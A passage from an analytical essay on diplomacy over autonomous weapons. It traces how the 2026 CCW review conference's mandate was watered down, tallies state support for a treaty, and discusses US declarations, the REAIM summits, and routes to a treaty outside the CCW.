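Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked members to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW like the one on lasers. They wanted a draft within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

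The conference opened on 16 November and should have ended on the 20th. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes to the wording over the last two days. Lex International, which published these articles, campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts report the same outcome.

| When | What the draft asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Mid-October, seven states | Negotiate for 25 days and submit a draft protocol in 2027 |
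| 23 October, Schialer | Negotiate for 15 days a year and finish a draft protocol by 2028 |
| 19 November, evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Overnight | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
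| 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The members dropped the word "protocol", leaving open whether the result would bind anyone. They also dropped "prohibitions and restrictions", and with it any promise about the result's content. Russia objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

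A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself persuaded the UN General Assembly to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, whereas the experts on autonomous weapons will draft a text first and then recommend whether it should be binding. The members will decide that by consensus, so Russia or the United States can refuse again in 2028.

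The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". It goes slightly beyond the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to produce a whole instrument instead of a set of elements. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty.

Russia did most of the visible blocking. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegates continued informally. Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their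 demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

This makes any one opponent's influence hard to measure. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a text can stay fairly quiet while another takes the blame for stopping it. Nobody knows whether the United States would have blocked the word "negotiate" alone if Russia had accepted it.

### How many states wanted binding rules

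Estimates of support for a treaty range from 98 states to 130, mostly because they count different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count made halfway through the review conference. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a looser test. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, puts the number at around 100, and Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites The Guardian's figure of more than 100. Løvold cites 130, which counts states that have signalled support for a treaty, whether or not they belong to the CCW.

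On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution that urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. These 163 votes are the largest number but also the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution does not say the instrument must be binding.

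Even the lowest count is about three-quarters of the CCW's membership, but only about a dozen of the supporters backed the one-year deadline.

### American declarations and international summits

The United States has had much more success with non-binding rules. In February 2023 it presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that join say they will review whether their military AI is lawful, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version governments joined that November left this out. Many of the declaration's more than 50 supporters are American allies, and China, Russia and India have not joined.

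The US declaration is the best evidence that leaders in military AI help to write the rules. The United States drafted it, dozens of governments accepted it, and much of it resembles existing Pentagon policy. But the United States was also an early regulator, whose 2012 directive was one of the first national policies on autonomous weapons, and its allies had reasons to join that had little to do with AI. China also has advanced military AI, but it has no declaration with a comparable following.

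The declaration's later history shows how easily that kind of influence lapses. Its members used to help states build their capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* proposes that some of this work be taken over by the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first REAIM document in The Hague. About as many endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

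Support held up when only China stayed out, but fell sharply when the United States also stayed out. This suggests that the American signature mattered to other governments, although relations between the United States and its allies had also worsened by then, which could explain the fall instead.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which countries favour responsible AI but fear a disadvantage if their enemies ignore the rules (BTW Media). That fear explains why a state might break a rule, but it is a weaker explanation for refusing to sign one that has no legal force. A government that expected to break the rules could have signed and lost nothing. The two countries that did not sign probably had another objection, and the United States had already stated its own at the United Nations.

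### The American case against a global regime

In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had written. In November 2025 it voted against a similar one (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the second resolution, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

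The American delegation said that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution asked states to address the opportunities and dangers of military AI, and provided for a three-day meeting in 2026 and a summary of the discussion, which is far from centralised control. The objection makes more sense as a worry about where such meetings lead. Rabitz's theory that states later turn weak early guidelines into law gives that worry some support, but it is an equally good reason to attend and write the guidelines.

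The United States also opposed a second resolution, on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans keep ultimate control. Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed almost the same principle in November 2024, so the American vote shows a change in how the United States treats international texts on military AI, even those that repeat its own commitments. The vote is not good evidence that Washington wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

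China may be moving in the same direction. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* argues that both powers are abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare.

### Who wrote the texts and who stopped them

A state can influence a rule by writing it, weakening it or blocking it, and a powerful state can also make a rule less useful by ignoring it. People who recommend early adoption mostly promise that it will let a state write the rules.

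| State | Texts it wrote or sponsored | Texts it weakened, blocked or declined |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Political Declaration of 2023 | Weakened the September 2026 report; resisted a treaty mandate; declined the 2026 REAIM document |
| Russia | None with wide support | Weakened the September 2026 report; blocked the word "negotiate" |
| China | Papers setting out a narrow ban | Declined the REAIM documents of 2024 and 2026 |
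| Netherlands | The chair's draft in the CCW; with South Korea, REAIM and the 2024 UN resolution | None known |
| South Korea | With the Netherlands, REAIM and the 2024 UN resolution | Reportedly resisted binding rules in November 2026 |
| Austria | UN resolutions on autonomous weapons from 2023; with six others, the proposal for a protocol | None known |

Austria and the Netherlands, which are not leading military AI powers, drafted more of the international texts than Russia or China did. They did so by hosting meetings, chairing groups and finding co-sponsors. Austria's 2024 resolution, for example, led to two days of talks in New York in May 2025, attended by 96 states. The talks covered subjects that the CCW largely leaves out, such as police use of autonomous weapons.

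South Korea is a less clear example because it was both an early adopter and an active diplomat. It is a large arms exporter, and in the 2000s its companies developed an armed robot to guard the border with North Korea. It helped write the voluntary texts and then reportedly resisted a binding one, as one would expect from a state that wants responsible use but fears its neighbour.

Writing a text gives a state only limited control over it. The Dutch chair supplied the structure and much of the vocabulary of the CCW draft, but could not stop the United States and Russia from deleting important parts. Those two countries each brought about ten legal experts to the September session, nearly double the number from many other countries. Big, rich or determined governments can gain this advantage without adopting military AI.

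The veto depends even less on technology, since every CCW member has one, including Panama. India opposed negotiations in 2021 although it did not lead in military AI. Russia had the most visible effect on the November mandate, even though it trails the United States and China in AI.

Equal votes do not make states equally powerful. The majority gave way to Russia and the United States, spending a whole night rewriting a mandate to satisfy them, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve much less without them. It would probably not have done the same for Panama. But the two countries matter to such a treaty because of their armed forces as a whole, and they had that importance long before either used AI in a war.

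The leaders wanted to keep developing these weapons without new legal limits, and in November 2026 they could. A defender of early adoption could cite this as evidence of its influence, but early adoption probably affected what those states wanted more than what they were able to get. A government that has set up an autonomous warfare command has more to lose from a ban, and so has more reason to use a veto that it already had.

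### What Israel and Ukraine have gained from using the weapons

Israel adopted autonomous weapons earlier than almost anyone. Since the 1990s its industry has sold the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it without further orders. More recently, its army has used AI to suggest targets in Gaza. In the CCW, Israel has helped keep the word "lethal" in the text and has questioned the phrase about human control. In 2025 it also initially supported a compromise under which the definition would not exclude weapons that injure without killing. Members without autonomous weapons took part in the same arguments on the same terms.

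Israel has not led any major text on military AI, and it has often been in a very small minority at the United Nations. Its influence is easier to see in the arms trade, since China, India, South Korea and Turkey all bought the Harpy. If Bode and Huelss are right that armies form norms through what they buy and how they train, those sales may have mattered more than Israel's diplomacy.

Ukraine has developed drones quickly during wartime, including some that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. It signed the 2026 REAIM document along with 34 other states, but no published account of the talks credits Ukraine with any of the wording. It has shared its experience with other armies more directly, for example by sending specialists to Denmark in 2025 to share what they knew about defending against drones.

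The war has also influenced the debate over a treaty. Campaigners for one cite reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons, while governments that fear Russia can cite the war as a reason not to rule out such weapons. Ukraine does not control how either side uses the war in its arguments. According to ABC News, activists think that drones that strike targets independently have appeared only in select instances so far. State practice is therefore probably still too limited to create customary law that favours Ukraine or anyone else.

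### Routes outside the CCW

States can veto rules only in forums that give them a veto. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to pursue rules in other forums. Bruun and colleagues suggest that supporters could negotiate through the UN General Assembly, or write their own treaty outside the United Nations, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions.

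The General Assembly does not need consensus, and supporters of another treaty have already used it to get round a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Important decisions there need two-thirds of the states voting for or against, so 129 of the 193 members are always enough. If the 130 states that have signalled support for a treaty on autonomous weapons all voted for it, it would narrowly pass even if every other member voted against.

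Winning the vote would not bring in the states whose membership the supporters most need. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after negotiations that the Assembly had authorised. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or given up a warhead because of it.

In 2025 most states still thought the CCW was the best place for rules on autonomous weapons, because the main military powers belong to it. The weak mandate may keep them there for another two years, since a promise to produce an instrument by 2028 gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. An outright refusal would have given the majority a clear reason to leave. A diplomat who attended the talks told Reuters that a protocol "at least" remained possible. By 2028, armies will have bought more of these weapons and will be less willing to give them up.

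If supporters leave, their treaty could still affect exporters that refuse to join. Israel, Turkey and South Korea sell weapons abroad, and they would lose customers if a treaty stopped a hundred states from buying certain autonomous weapons. The treaty would restrain the United States, Russia and China less, because their own forces are large enough to keep their manufacturers in business.
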